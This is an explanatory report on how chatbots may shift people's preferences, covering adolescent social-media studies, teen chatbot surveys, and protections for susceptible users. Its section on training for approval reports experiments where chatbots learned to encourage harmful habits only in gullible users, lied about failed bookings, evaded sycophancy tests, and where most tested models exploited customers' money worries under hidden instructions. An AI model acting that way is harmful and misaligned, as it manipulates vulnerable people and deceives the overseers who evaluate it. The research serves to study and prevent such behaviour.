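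Since everyone had the same number of sessions, these changes can't come from lonelier or more trusting people choosing to talk more. But nobody was assigned fewer sessions or none, so the trial does not show how people's answers would have changed without the chatbot. Answers may drift for other reasons when people are asked the same questions every day for a week. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is sounder, but Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation. The trial also excluded people who missed a day, so its participants were probably unusually committed.

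Some outcomes in the study by Akbulut and colleagues are closer to preferences than those of the other studies. They report that seeking advice from the chatbot can influence how willing people say they are to seek advice from other people, and that personalised chatbots changed some attitudes to asking for advice and sharing information. They also describe an earlier randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which chatbots designed to seek a relationship with the user had some effect on attachment. Giving the chatbots access to earlier conversations did not affect social and emotional health, but it did make people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

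A trial would have to randomise the amount of use to separate the effect of heavy use from the reasons for it. One design would ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour. This would estimate the effect of asking ordinary users to talk more, which may differ from the effect on people who choose to talk for hours. A better trial for the second group would recruit people who already use chatbots heavily, ask a randomly chosen half to cut down, and follow both halves for several months. Finding no difference between the halves would not prove that the earlier use had been harmless, because cutting down might not reverse changes it had already caused.

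## Evidence on children and adolescents

The experiments on chatbot persuasion described so far are mostly about adults, so their averages are no direct evidence about a 13-year-old.

### Why experiments leave minors out

One reason is that researchers usually need a parent's permission as well as the child's agreement, and many parents never reply. *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* (Marciano, Driver et al., 2022) drew on a Swiss panel of 1,419 students. The parents of 264 agreed to let their children install an app that logged phone use, and 95 of those children took part. If parents who don't reply also supervise phone use less, samples may leave out the children researchers most want to study.

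Ethics also limits experiments on children. Adults can agree to let a chatbot mislead them and be told the truth afterwards. A child is less able to judge what that involves, so an ethics committee has good reason to refuse the same study with children. Many platforms also set a minimum age, and some younger children get in by giving a false date of birth. A company's own experiments may then include these children but count them as adults.

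Most of what we know about minors therefore comes from observational studies, the most detailed of which are about social media.

### An estimate for each adolescent

A group centred on the University of Amsterdam has tried to estimate the effect of social media separately for each adolescent it studied. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) recruited 63 pupils aged 14 and 15 from one Dutch school. Six times a day for a week, the researchers prompted the pupils by phone to rate how happy they felt at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7, and to report how long they had spent on social media in the past hour. The pupils completed 2,155 reports, about 34 each.

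On average, pupils felt neither better nor worse when they had used social media than when they hadn't. For passive use (reading and watching without posting or replying), the association differed between pupils. Beyens and colleagues counted a pupil as affected if the correlation between passive use and happiness was above 0.10 or below -0.10. By that standard, 44% (27 pupils) were unaffected, 46% (28 pupils) felt better and 10% (6 pupils) felt worse.

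The follow-up, *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being* (2024), collected 34,930 reports from 387 adolescents over three weeks. It distinguished sending private messages, reading them, and scrolling through public posts. Only one adolescent fitted the pattern many researchers had expected, in which messaging friends improves well-being and scrolling reduces it. About 45% had no change in well-being with any of the three kinds of use, 28% had only declines, and 26% had only gains.

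| Study | Outcome | Counted as affected beyond | Worse | Unaffected | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyens and colleagues, 63 adolescents | Happiness after passive use | ±0.10 | 10% | 44% | 46% |
| *Social Media Use and Adolescents’ Well-Being*, 387 adolescents | Happiness, three kinds of use | ±0.05 | 28% | 45% | 26% |
| *Social media use and adolescents’ self-esteem*, the same 387 | Self-esteem | ±0.10 | 8% | 88% | 4% |

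The last row comes from *Social media use and adolescents' self-esteem* (2021), which studied the same adolescents over the same three weeks. It looks much more reassuring than the row above it, partly because its threshold is twice as high. The effect of the higher threshold can be estimated from *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed data from 297 of these adolescents. Its estimated effects on happiness had a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.07. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about 48% of them are beyond ±0.05, but only about 16% are beyond ±0.10. Neither threshold is obviously right. A correlation of 0.10 means that social media use accounts for 1% of the variation in a person's mood, and a correlation of 0.05 means that it accounts for a quarter of 1%.

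A newer study found more negative results. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2026) collected 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days to study how social media use relates to well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For 60% of the adolescents, social media use had consistently negative associations with these outcomes. For another 13.6%, it had positive associations with some outcomes and negative associations with others.

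The studies differ in too many ways to show whether social media became more harmful between them. The earlier reports covered the past hour, and the newer ones covered a whole day. The 387 adolescents in the earlier study reported on Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. The diaries also covered TikTok and YouTube, which both had negative associations, as did Instagram, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive ones or none.

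### What the reports measure

None of these studies measured preferences. An adolescent who feels better or worse after an hour of videos may or may not come to want different things.

The studies also measured associations over time, although their titles and abstracts describe these as effects. Comparing each adolescent with themselves removes lasting differences, such as a gloomy temperament or a strict school. Asking about use in the past hour and mood right now ensures that the use came before the reported mood. But the studies did not randomly assign use, so something else could have affected both use and mood. A pupil stuck at home on a rainy Sunday may scroll more and feel worse because of the rain, and another may feel better and message friends all evening because something good has happened.

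Changes in mood can also come before changes in phone use. Marciano and colleagues analyzed 45 days of phone-use logs from 82 adolescents and found that higher well-being predicted longer use later. If some people use their phones more when they are happy and others use them less, their correlations between phone use and mood will differ even if the phone has no effect on anyone.

### Do noisy estimates create types?

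The most persistent critics of the Amsterdam work, a group of psychologists and communication researchers, accept that people differ but object to sorting them by estimates that are mostly noise. Suppose, for example, that social media affected nobody's mood, and an investigator calculated a separate correlation for each adolescent from 35 reports. By chance alone, about 28% of adolescents would have correlations below −0.10 and another 28% above 0.10, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that there were three types of adolescent.

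The Amsterdam studies are partly protected from this because their models use partial pooling, which pulls each estimate towards the average. But the individual estimates are still uncertain. In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalysed the data on the 63 pupils and calculated a margin of error for each. They treated a difference of less than 0.14 points on the happiness scale as too small to notice. Only one pupil's association was credibly larger than that, and that pupil felt better after passive use. The other 62 results were inconclusive, so they don't show that passive use had no effect on those pupils.

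Vuorre and colleagues also objected to estimating a share of the population by counting how many individual estimates pass a threshold. Partial pooling makes those estimates less spread out than the true associations, so the count gives the wrong share. In the reanalysis, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.27, while the model's estimate of the true standard deviation was 0.42. They therefore calculated the shares from areas under the model's bell curve, which had that larger standard deviation and a mean of 0.17 points.

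| Association with passive use | Original count | Share of the population, recalculated | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 23% | 8% to 39% |
| None to speak of | 44% | 24% | 17% to 37% |
| Positive | 46% | 53% | 36% to 69% |

The correction more than doubles the estimated share of adolescents who feel worse, though the two columns also use different thresholds. The critique therefore undermines claims that social media is bad for a particular pupil, but it doesn't imply that fewer pupils feel worse. It also assumes that the effects follow a bell curve, and a curve this wide always has a sizeable negative tail, whether or not anyone in the data belongs there.

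In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, the critics Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) propose that researchers report a heterogeneity interval, the range that contains 95% of the individual associations in the population, and say in advance how large an association has to be to matter. Their worked example is passive Instagram use among the 60 pupils who reported on Instagram. Each extra five minutes was associated with an average rise in happiness of 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24 between pupils, so the interval runs from −0.41 to 0.53. If only a change of a full point matters, almost nobody has an association that large.

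That threshold is very high for five minutes of scrolling. If each five minutes had the same effect, a pupil at the bottom of the interval who scrolled for half an hour would lose about 2.5 points. Johannes and colleagues reasonably say that it is up to researchers to choose and defend such thresholds, but this example shows how much the answer can depend on that choice.

Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024), in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*, reply that their later studies already do much of this. They set the threshold of 0.05 before collecting data, asked each person for 126 reports, and tested each person's estimate for statistical significance. For browsing, 60% of the 387 adolescents had estimates near zero, 20% had negative estimates (5% significantly so), and 20% had positive ones (3% significantly so). They consider it safe to assume that 5% of young people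 are harmed, which would be nearly four million in the United States.

Chance could account for some of the 5%. If browsing affected nobody, an ordinary significance test on each adolescent would flag about 2.5% in each direction. The 3% with positive results are close to that figure, but the 5% with negative results, about 19 adolescents, are twice as many. Partial pooling produces fewer false alarms than separate tests, so more of the negative results may be real than this comparison suggests. The tests must also have missed some adolescents who were affected, since Valkenburg and colleagues say that for someone with fewer than 50 reports, an association had to reach about 0.20 to be significant.

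A small group of adolescents probably does tend to feel worse after browsing. The inference that four million Americans are harmed is much weaker, because it applies a figure for momentary happiness in Dutch pupils to the mental health of American children and treats an association as an effect.

Vuorre and colleagues would rather see studies of what explains the differences, and on this point the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Valkenburg and colleagues found that browsing was negatively associated with well-being for 25% of adolescents who felt envious while browsing, compared with 13% of those who did not. Investigators can at least measure envy in new people.

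### Does the same adolescent stay susceptible?

The Amsterdam group has sometimes called adolescents "negative susceptibles" or "positive susceptibles", which implies that susceptibility is a stable trait. Pouwels and colleagues tested whether it is stable by repeating the three-week study with the same 297 adolescents about six months later. The first round was in late 2019 and the second in June 2020, just after the first Dutch COVID-19 lockdown.

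| Outcome | Correlation between the two rounds: person's usual level | Correlation between the two rounds: person's estimated effect | Changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.73 | 0.11 | 51% |
| Self-esteem | 0.68 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Closeness to friends | 0.72 | 0.05 | 68% |

Adolescents who were happier than others in 2019 were mostly still happier in 2020, but knowing who had felt worse after using social media in 2019 was almost no help in predicting who would in 2020. Only 3% had a negative estimate for happiness (below −0.05) both times, which is about what we would expect if the two rounds were unrelated. On a bell curve with the published means and standard deviations, about 28% of the first estimates and 12% of the second would be negative, and 12% of 28% is 3.4%. For self-esteem, the same calculation gives 6% and the actual figure was 9%, so those estimates may be slightly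 stable.

Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects themselves changed, perhaps because friendships, moods and what people see online change. That may be right, and the lockdown was an unusually large disruption. On average, social media use was associated with greater closeness to friends after the lockdown but not before it.

But noise would also produce low correlations. If half of the variation between the estimates in each round were noise, even a perfectly stable susceptibility would give a correlation of only 0.5, and the observed 0.11 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.22. The second round also had fewer completed questionnaires (58%, down from 77%) and asked about social media use differently. The results therefore show that three weeks of six questionnaires a day were not enough to identify adolescents who would still be in the same category half a year later,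 but they don't show that susceptibility is unstable by nature.

No comparable study has followed minors' responses to chatbots.

### Minors who turn to chatbots

The evidence on minors and chatbots consists mainly of surveys about who uses chatbots for emotional support. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had, 43% did so at least monthly, 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it.

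The sample includes young adults, who were more likely to do this (the odds were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14), so the share among minors must be below 19%. That share is probably rising, however, since the overall figure was 13.1% in a similar survey in early 2025, described in HealthDay's *13 percent of US teens, young adults use generative AI* (2025).

In the largest study, Bonnesen, Krygsman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada. The University of Ottawa summarises the results in *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. About 21% of the students had used AI for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of these, 57.7% scored above a questionnaire's clinical threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the other students. Horváth (2026) explains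 in *Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* that such a score makes a diagnosable anxiety or depressive disorder likely but is not a diagnosis.

Figures like these depend heavily on the question asked. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that only about 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. The Canadian question also covered advice about friends and family, which a teenager might not think of as mental health.

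### Which came first?

The Canadian percentages imply roughly these numbers of students.

| | Serious emotional problems | No serious problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI for emotional support | 4,850 | 3,560 | 8,410 |
| Did not | 9,160 | 22,200 | 31,350 |
| Total | 14,010 | 25,760 | 39,760 |

In the table, serious problems are twice as common among students who confide in AI as among those who don't. If students had taken up this habit at random, this would mean it had raised the rate of serious problems by 28.5 percentage points, which would be a very large harm. However, 35% of students with serious problems have confided in AI, compared with 14% of the rest. The same table would appear if AI had harmed nobody and distressed students were simply two and a half times as likely to try it. It would also appear, with different starting numbers, if AI had helped some of them.

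A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these cases, and a larger sample would not help. Bonnesen and colleagues adjusted for loneliness, how much students felt they mattered to others, demographics and using AI for schoolwork. Serious problems were then 26% more common among students who used AI for emotional support, down from 98% before the adjustment. The remaining gap is hard to interpret as an effect of that use. Adjusting for loneliness is right if lonely students turn to chatbots, but if chatbots make students lonelier, it removes part of the harm from the estimate. Students can also be distressed for reasons that no question covered, such as their parents' divorce.

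Some evidence suggests that distress comes first. In the American survey, young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot as well, as we would expect if troubled people look for help wherever they can find it. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

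That is a single study, and the direction may differ between people. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that, in this mostly older group, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later. It also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. These opposing associations could easily produce an average near zero.

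The table also shows that about 65% of the students with serious problems had never confided in AI, so using chatbot habits to find children in trouble could miss many of them.

### Are minors easier to influence?

Many people assume that children and adolescents are more easily influenced than adults. One reason to think so, according to *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026), is that many teenagers are still learning to check facts and judge health advice, so they may accept what a chatbot suggests. For example, a teenager who worries about their body might follow a restrictive diet because a chatbot proposed it.

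An experiment by Lisa Knoll and colleagues (2015) offers some support for the idea that younger people are more easily influenced. In it, 563 visitors to a London museum, aged 8 to 59, rated how risky everyday situations were. They then saw ratings that supposedly came from teenagers or from adults, and rated the situations again. People of all ages moved towards the ratings they had seen, and younger people moved further. The experiment measured a change in belief and gave everyone the same influence, so the age difference concerns susceptibility rather than exposure.

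Most age groups moved further towards adults' ratings than towards teenagers', but those aged 12 to 14 moved further towards teenagers'. Young adolescents seem to be especially open to influence from other teenagers, rather than from people in general. It is hard to guess whether a chatbot seems more like a peer or an adult to a 13-year-old. A companion chatbot that plays a teenager may well influence young adolescents more than one that sounds like a teacher.

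Laurence Steinberg and Kathryn Monahan (2007) asked more than 3,600 people aged 10 to 30 how they respond to pressure from friends. Self-reported resistance rose steadily between 14 and 18, and changed little before or after. If resistance to chatbots develops the same way, experiments on adults are a poor guide to minors, even when they find no differences by age. Costello and colleagues found that age did not reliably predict how much a chatbot changed people's beliefs, but all of their participants were past the ages at which Steinberg and Monahan saw resistance rise.

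Research on AI adds little so far. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that, in the Canadian study, the link between emotional AI use and distress did not differ significantly by school level. If chatbots caused the distress and younger children were much more susceptible, we might expect a stronger link among them. But the link may not be causal, so this is weak evidence against greater susceptibility in younger children.

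*Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) compared adults aged 18 to 24 with adults aged 48 to 54. The younger group used chatbots more, took more comfort from them, and was lonelier. It would be wrong to extrapolate this age trend down to 13-year-olds, because the two groups differ in birth year as well as age, and people who grew up with smartphones may remain comfortable with chatbots all their lives.

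People who make this claim also tend to conflate susceptibility, exposure and vulnerability, though young people may be higher on one and lower on another. In the American survey, the youngest respondents were the least likely to ask chatbots for mental health advice, so their exposure on that topic is lower, but their vulnerability is probably higher. A 13-year-old who loses interest in school or in seeing friends has more to lose than a 40-year-old who changes a hobby, even if both are equally easy to influence.

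Susceptibility is the part that an experiment could measure without much risk. Researchers could have a chatbot correct harmless misconceptions, such as the idea that goldfish forget everything within seconds, using the same conversation for 13-year-olds, 16-year-olds and adults. A control group in each age band would talk to the chatbot about something else. With parents' consent, few ethics committees should object to teaching children something true. The experiment would measure changes in beliefs, not preferences, and people who easily accept a correction may not easily accept a falsehood. It would still provide an estimate of how susceptibility differs by age, which is now a guess.

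## Protecting the people most easily influenced

A system can treat easily influenced people differently even if nobody has identified them. Training a chatbot to please its users may be enough to cause this, because some people give high ratings to a chatbot that encourages them in something harmful.

### Training for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to act as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10, as the user might. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process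 with new conversations.

The chatbot also read a short profile of each user. In one version of the experiment, 2% of the profiles contained hints that the user was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and these users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their habit. The other profiles described people who made their own decisions, and these users did not reward such encouragement. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave the rest proper advice. In one published conversation, a trusting pharmacist wants to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot calls the plan clever.

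These invented ratings for 1,000 users show how a search for approval can lead there.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from 980 independent users | Rating from 20 gullible users | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the gullible users | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Encouraging only the gullible users wins by a tenth of a point. A developer who watched the average rating would see a slight improvement.

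Standard tests missed much of the harm. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots public tests of toxicity and of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot scored about the same as before training, probably because the test questions contained no hint that the person asking was gullible. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In another setting with this filtering, a chatbot that booked tickets stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking.

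A chatbot can learn whom to target from hints unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. When the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for these users and blue for the others, the chatbot learned to target them faster than when the profiles described their character. When the starting information was identical for all users, it learned to use the conversation itself to tell whom to encourage, though it made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of those with users who did not.

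The experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, because Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond. It also measured what the chatbot wrote, not whether anyone's preferences changed. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming", and reserve a stronger term, "tampering", for cases where a system alters what people value. The models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones. The experiment shows that targeting can arise without anyone intending it, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

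### Newer models and customers in trouble

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 newer models for a related problem, in which the pressure comes from a hidden instruction rather than from training. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options, such as taking a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund. They recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then had the model act as a company's assistant and told it to get the customer to choose the other option. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer said money was extremely tight, and the other said it was not an issue.

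Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. The instruction made the nine open models use the customer's situation to push the option more often. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it was not, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models did this slightly less to customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject than to those who claimed to know it well.

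The models varied widely. For money worries, the difference was 21.6 points in the newest Gemini model and negative in GPT-5.4-mini, which in one case advised a customer short of money not to pay for the seat selection it had been instructed to sell. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the company's option. Developers can therefore build models that don't use customers' troubles against them, as some already have.

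These customers were also invented, and each got only one reply. For evidence on real people, Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026), in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. This change in choices may or may not reflect a change in preferences. None of these experiments shows a system both learning from real people's ratings who is easy to influence and then changing what those people want.

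### The identification dilemma

An obvious response is to find the people most at risk and give them extra protection. This argument explains why doing so may backfire:

1. Targeted protection requires knowing who is susceptible.
2. That knowledge has to come from sensitive data.
3. The same estimate would help anyone who wants to exploit these people.
4. Therefore, building the estimate can endanger the people it should protect.

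Targeted protection requires some way to identify the people who need it, and sometimes they can identify themselves. Some gamblers ask casinos to refuse them entry, and a user could similarly tell a chatbot never to discuss betting, without anyone having to estimate how easily they are influenced. This helps only people who recognise their own weakness, and many may not.

The claim about sensitive data understates the problem, because information that few people would keep secret can also reveal who is easily influenced. In one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a user's favourite colour was all the chatbot needed. Trust in AI, the strongest personal predictor of susceptibility in the conspiracy experiments, isn't something people usually hide either. The conclusion that someone is easily influenced is sensitive whatever data it came from, so a law that restricts only certain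 kinds of data will leave many ways to reach it.

An estimate of susceptibility can be used both to protect people and to exploit them, because the people who most need shielding from persuasion are those on whom it works best. An estimate of vulnerability is less useful to an exploiter. Knowing that Jo, from the earlier example, is deep in debt shows that betting would harm him, but not that he would be easy to talk into it. A payday lender might still buy a list of people in debt, however. Williams and colleagues offer tentative evidence that the same label can prompt either protection or exploitation. They suspect that the word "gullible" at first made their safety-trained chatbot more careful with a user, which would explain why it learned to target people by colour more quickly than by gullibility. After training, the word "gullible" triggered the harmful behaviour.

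How much danger the estimate adds depends on what would happen without it. Training had already produced something like an estimate in the chatbot, though nobody had asked for one. If a company's system already singles people out, refusing to study susceptibility won't protect them, and may only keep the company from noticing. But a list of names is much easier to copy, sell or steal than a pattern in a model, so the argument still counts against storing such a list.

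One way to reduce the risk is for an independent body to hold the estimates, so that the company never sees them. But the company can still see who gets the protection. If flagged users stop getting suggestions about betting, the company will be able to identify them from its own records. The independent body could hide them by also protecting four randomly chosen unflagged users for every flagged one, so that the company could be only 20% sure that any protected user was flagged. Those four users, however, would lose their betting suggestions even though nothing about them called for it.

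Another option is to keep the estimate on the user's device. A program on the phone could read a chatbot's replies and warn the user about those most likely to sway them, without reporting to anyone. This suits warnings better than changes to a feed, because the feed's operator would have to know what to change. Building the program would still require data from many people, and a controlling partner with access to the phone might learn things the user wants to keep private.

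The law can also limit what the data may be used for. For example, the California State Senate's summary of a 2026 bill on companion chatbots lists prohibitions on advertising and on selling, sharing and using children's data. Such limits don't stop thieves, and outsiders can't easily tell how a company uses an estimate internally. The paired messages that Jiang and colleagues used are a partial solution, because an auditor can send them to any chatbot without the company's help or any real person's data. However, they reveal only the weaknesses that the auditor thinks to test, and few auditors would think to test favourite colours.

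### Counting the mistakes

A detector of susceptible people also makes mistakes, and when the people it looks for are rare, most of its alarms are false. Its sensitivity is the share of susceptible people whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of other people whom it leaves alone. If a fraction $p$ of users are susceptible, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

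Suppose that 2% of a million users, or 20,000 people, are susceptible, and that both rates are 90%. The detector flags 18,000 of them and misses 2,000. It also flags 10% of the other 980,000 users, or 98,000 people. The table compares this with some alternatives.

| Detector | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 18,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 16% |
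| 99% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 19,800 | 98,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 18,000 | 9,800 | 2,000 | 65% |
| Two 90% tests, flagging only people who fail both | 16,200 | 9,800 | 3,800 | 62% |

The share of correct flags rises a lot when fewer people who aren't susceptible are wrongly flagged, but barely changes when more of the susceptible people are found. The last row holds only if the two tests make unrelated errors, and in practice both might wrongly flag someone because they write emotionally.

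Even 90% is optimistic, because Pouwels and colleagues' estimates of how adolescents respond to social media were barely consistent from one round to the next. A detector built on such data would be only slightly better than picking people at random.

Whether 98,000 wrong flags are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. In this example, flagging does more good than harm if the benefit of protecting one susceptible person is more than 5.4 times the harm of restricting one person who didn't need it. An occasional reminder that a chatbot can be wrong would probably meet that standard, but locking the account probably would not. Applying the same measure to all million users would also reach the 2,000 susceptible people whom flagging misses, but the benefit would then have to be more than 49 times the harm.

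Someone who wants to exploit people can tolerate far more mistakes. They lose almost nothing by sending a persuasive message to the wrong person, and susceptible people are nearly eight times as common among the 116,000 flagged users as among users in general. A detector can therefore be too inaccurate to justify restricting anybody and still be very good at finding targets. This makes the identification dilemma worse than the bare argument suggests.

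False alarms do less damage when the detector classifies the chatbot's replies instead of the person, because nobody is labelled as easily influenced. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploit a customer's situation. The best program was right 83% of the time on pushy replies, half of which were exploitative. If it were equally accurate on exploitative and non-exploitative replies, and only one reply in a hundred were exploitative, then among a million replies it would flag 8,300 correctly and 168,300 wrongly. Reviewers would have a great many replies to read.

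Worryingly, in conversations with the open models, these programs missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to customers who had disclosed a vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% for matched customers who had not. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because comforting someone and exploiting them involve many of the same words. The programs also did worse with a kind of vulnerability absent from their training.

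### Rules that protect everyone

Some protections work without identifying anyone. A developer could decide not to train on users' ratings, which would remove the incentive that Williams and colleagues studied. Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms require companies to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. Without knowing which users are susceptible, a company could also test a new feed in an experiment and hold it back if the effect on the worst-affected groups is too large.

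Truthfulness rules and later corrections both limited the damage in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but those experiments measured beliefs, not preferences. A chatbot that says only true things can still keep bringing up betting, and a feed of genuine chess clips can still give someone a taste for chess. It is also unclear what a correction would contain for a person who now simply enjoys gambling.

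Universal rules also have drawbacks for other users. A cap of one hour a day might help Ivan, who talks to his chatbot about football every evening, but it might also limit a housebound person's main source of conversation. It would not help Hana, because a single conversation moves her by 6 points. A ban on one-sided arguments would inconvenience a student preparing for a debate.

The usual objection to such rules is that they are paternalistic, because they override adults' own choices. That is a fair objection to a time limit, but a weak one to a rule against exploiting a customer's money worries, which restricts the company and takes away nothing the customer asked for. Rules of that kind burden other users so little that they can pass even the 49-to-1 test, and they should probably come first.

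### Protection by age

Lawmakers and developers use age more than any other category. It is easier to establish than susceptibility, and being labelled "under 18" carries less stigma than being labelled "gullible". But age is a rather poor stand-in for susceptibility. Suppose minors are 10% of a million users and twice as likely as adults to be susceptible. If 20,000 users are susceptible, about 3,600 of them are minors, so a rule for minors would miss 82% of susceptible users. If minors were five times as likely to be susceptible, the rule would still miss 64%. A better reason for such rules is that a given shift in preferences may harm a child more than an adult.

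The European Union's Digital Services Act covers online platforms such as social networks. Under Article 28, platforms open to minors must take proportionate measures to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. They must not show advertising based on profiling to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, but they don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. This avoids part of the identification dilemma but leaves some minors unprotected. It is less clear how far the act applies to private conversations with a chatbot. For adults, the most relevant rule is that very large platforms must offer a version of their recommender that doesn't use profiling, but people have to choose it themselves.

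The California Legislature went further in *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which covers companion chatbots, defined as systems able to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. For all users, operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring users in danger to crisis services. Operators have additional duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. The law excludes chatbots used only for customer service, so it would not cover the assistants that Jiang and colleagues imitated.

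When a duty depends on knowing a user's age, an operator has a reason not to find out. A newer law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, removes that incentive. Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that these protections include time limits, and that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. In a California State Assembly analysis of a twin bill, one group objects that the bill burdens startups and another that it protects children too little.

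An operator that applied protections such as time limits to everyone would also protect susceptible adults, without having to identify them. Most operators will probably prefer to check ages, because time limits would annoy their adult customers.

OpenAI already estimates its users' ages. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026) describes a system that considers the topics people discuss, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. It can treat someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Adults it misjudges can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

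Suppose such a system had 90% sensitivity and specificity and a tenth of its million users were minors. It would correctly flag 90,000 minors, miss 10,000, and wrongly flag 90,000 adults. Half of the flags would be right, compared with 16% for susceptibility, because minors are more common than susceptible users. But the wrongly flagged adults, who could easily include a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon, would have to hand over a photograph or accept the version for teenagers.

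Evasion is another problem. Predicting age from behaviour works even when a user gives a false date of birth, but a 15-year-old can still borrow a parent's account or move to a service with fewer safeguards. If the most determined users leave, the service will look safer partly because they are no longer on it.

A system that recognises a user as a minor may still fail to protect them. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, an advocacy group. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked about harming herself for 15 minutes without setting off an alert. On other accounts, even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder didn't set one off. A handful of tests can't establish an error rate, but they show the system can miss fairly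 obvious cases. Lowering the threshold for alerts would catch more of these cases but also send more false alarms to parents, including some whose children have good reason not to confide in them.

### Watching each user's own change

A system could compare each user with their own past instead of sorting people into categories. If someone's interest in betting rose sharply after a month with a chatbot, the system could point this out or stop mentioning betting. This could help an adult like Hana, whom an age check would not identify. It also doesn't require guessing who is susceptible in general, which helps if susceptibility depends on the topic.

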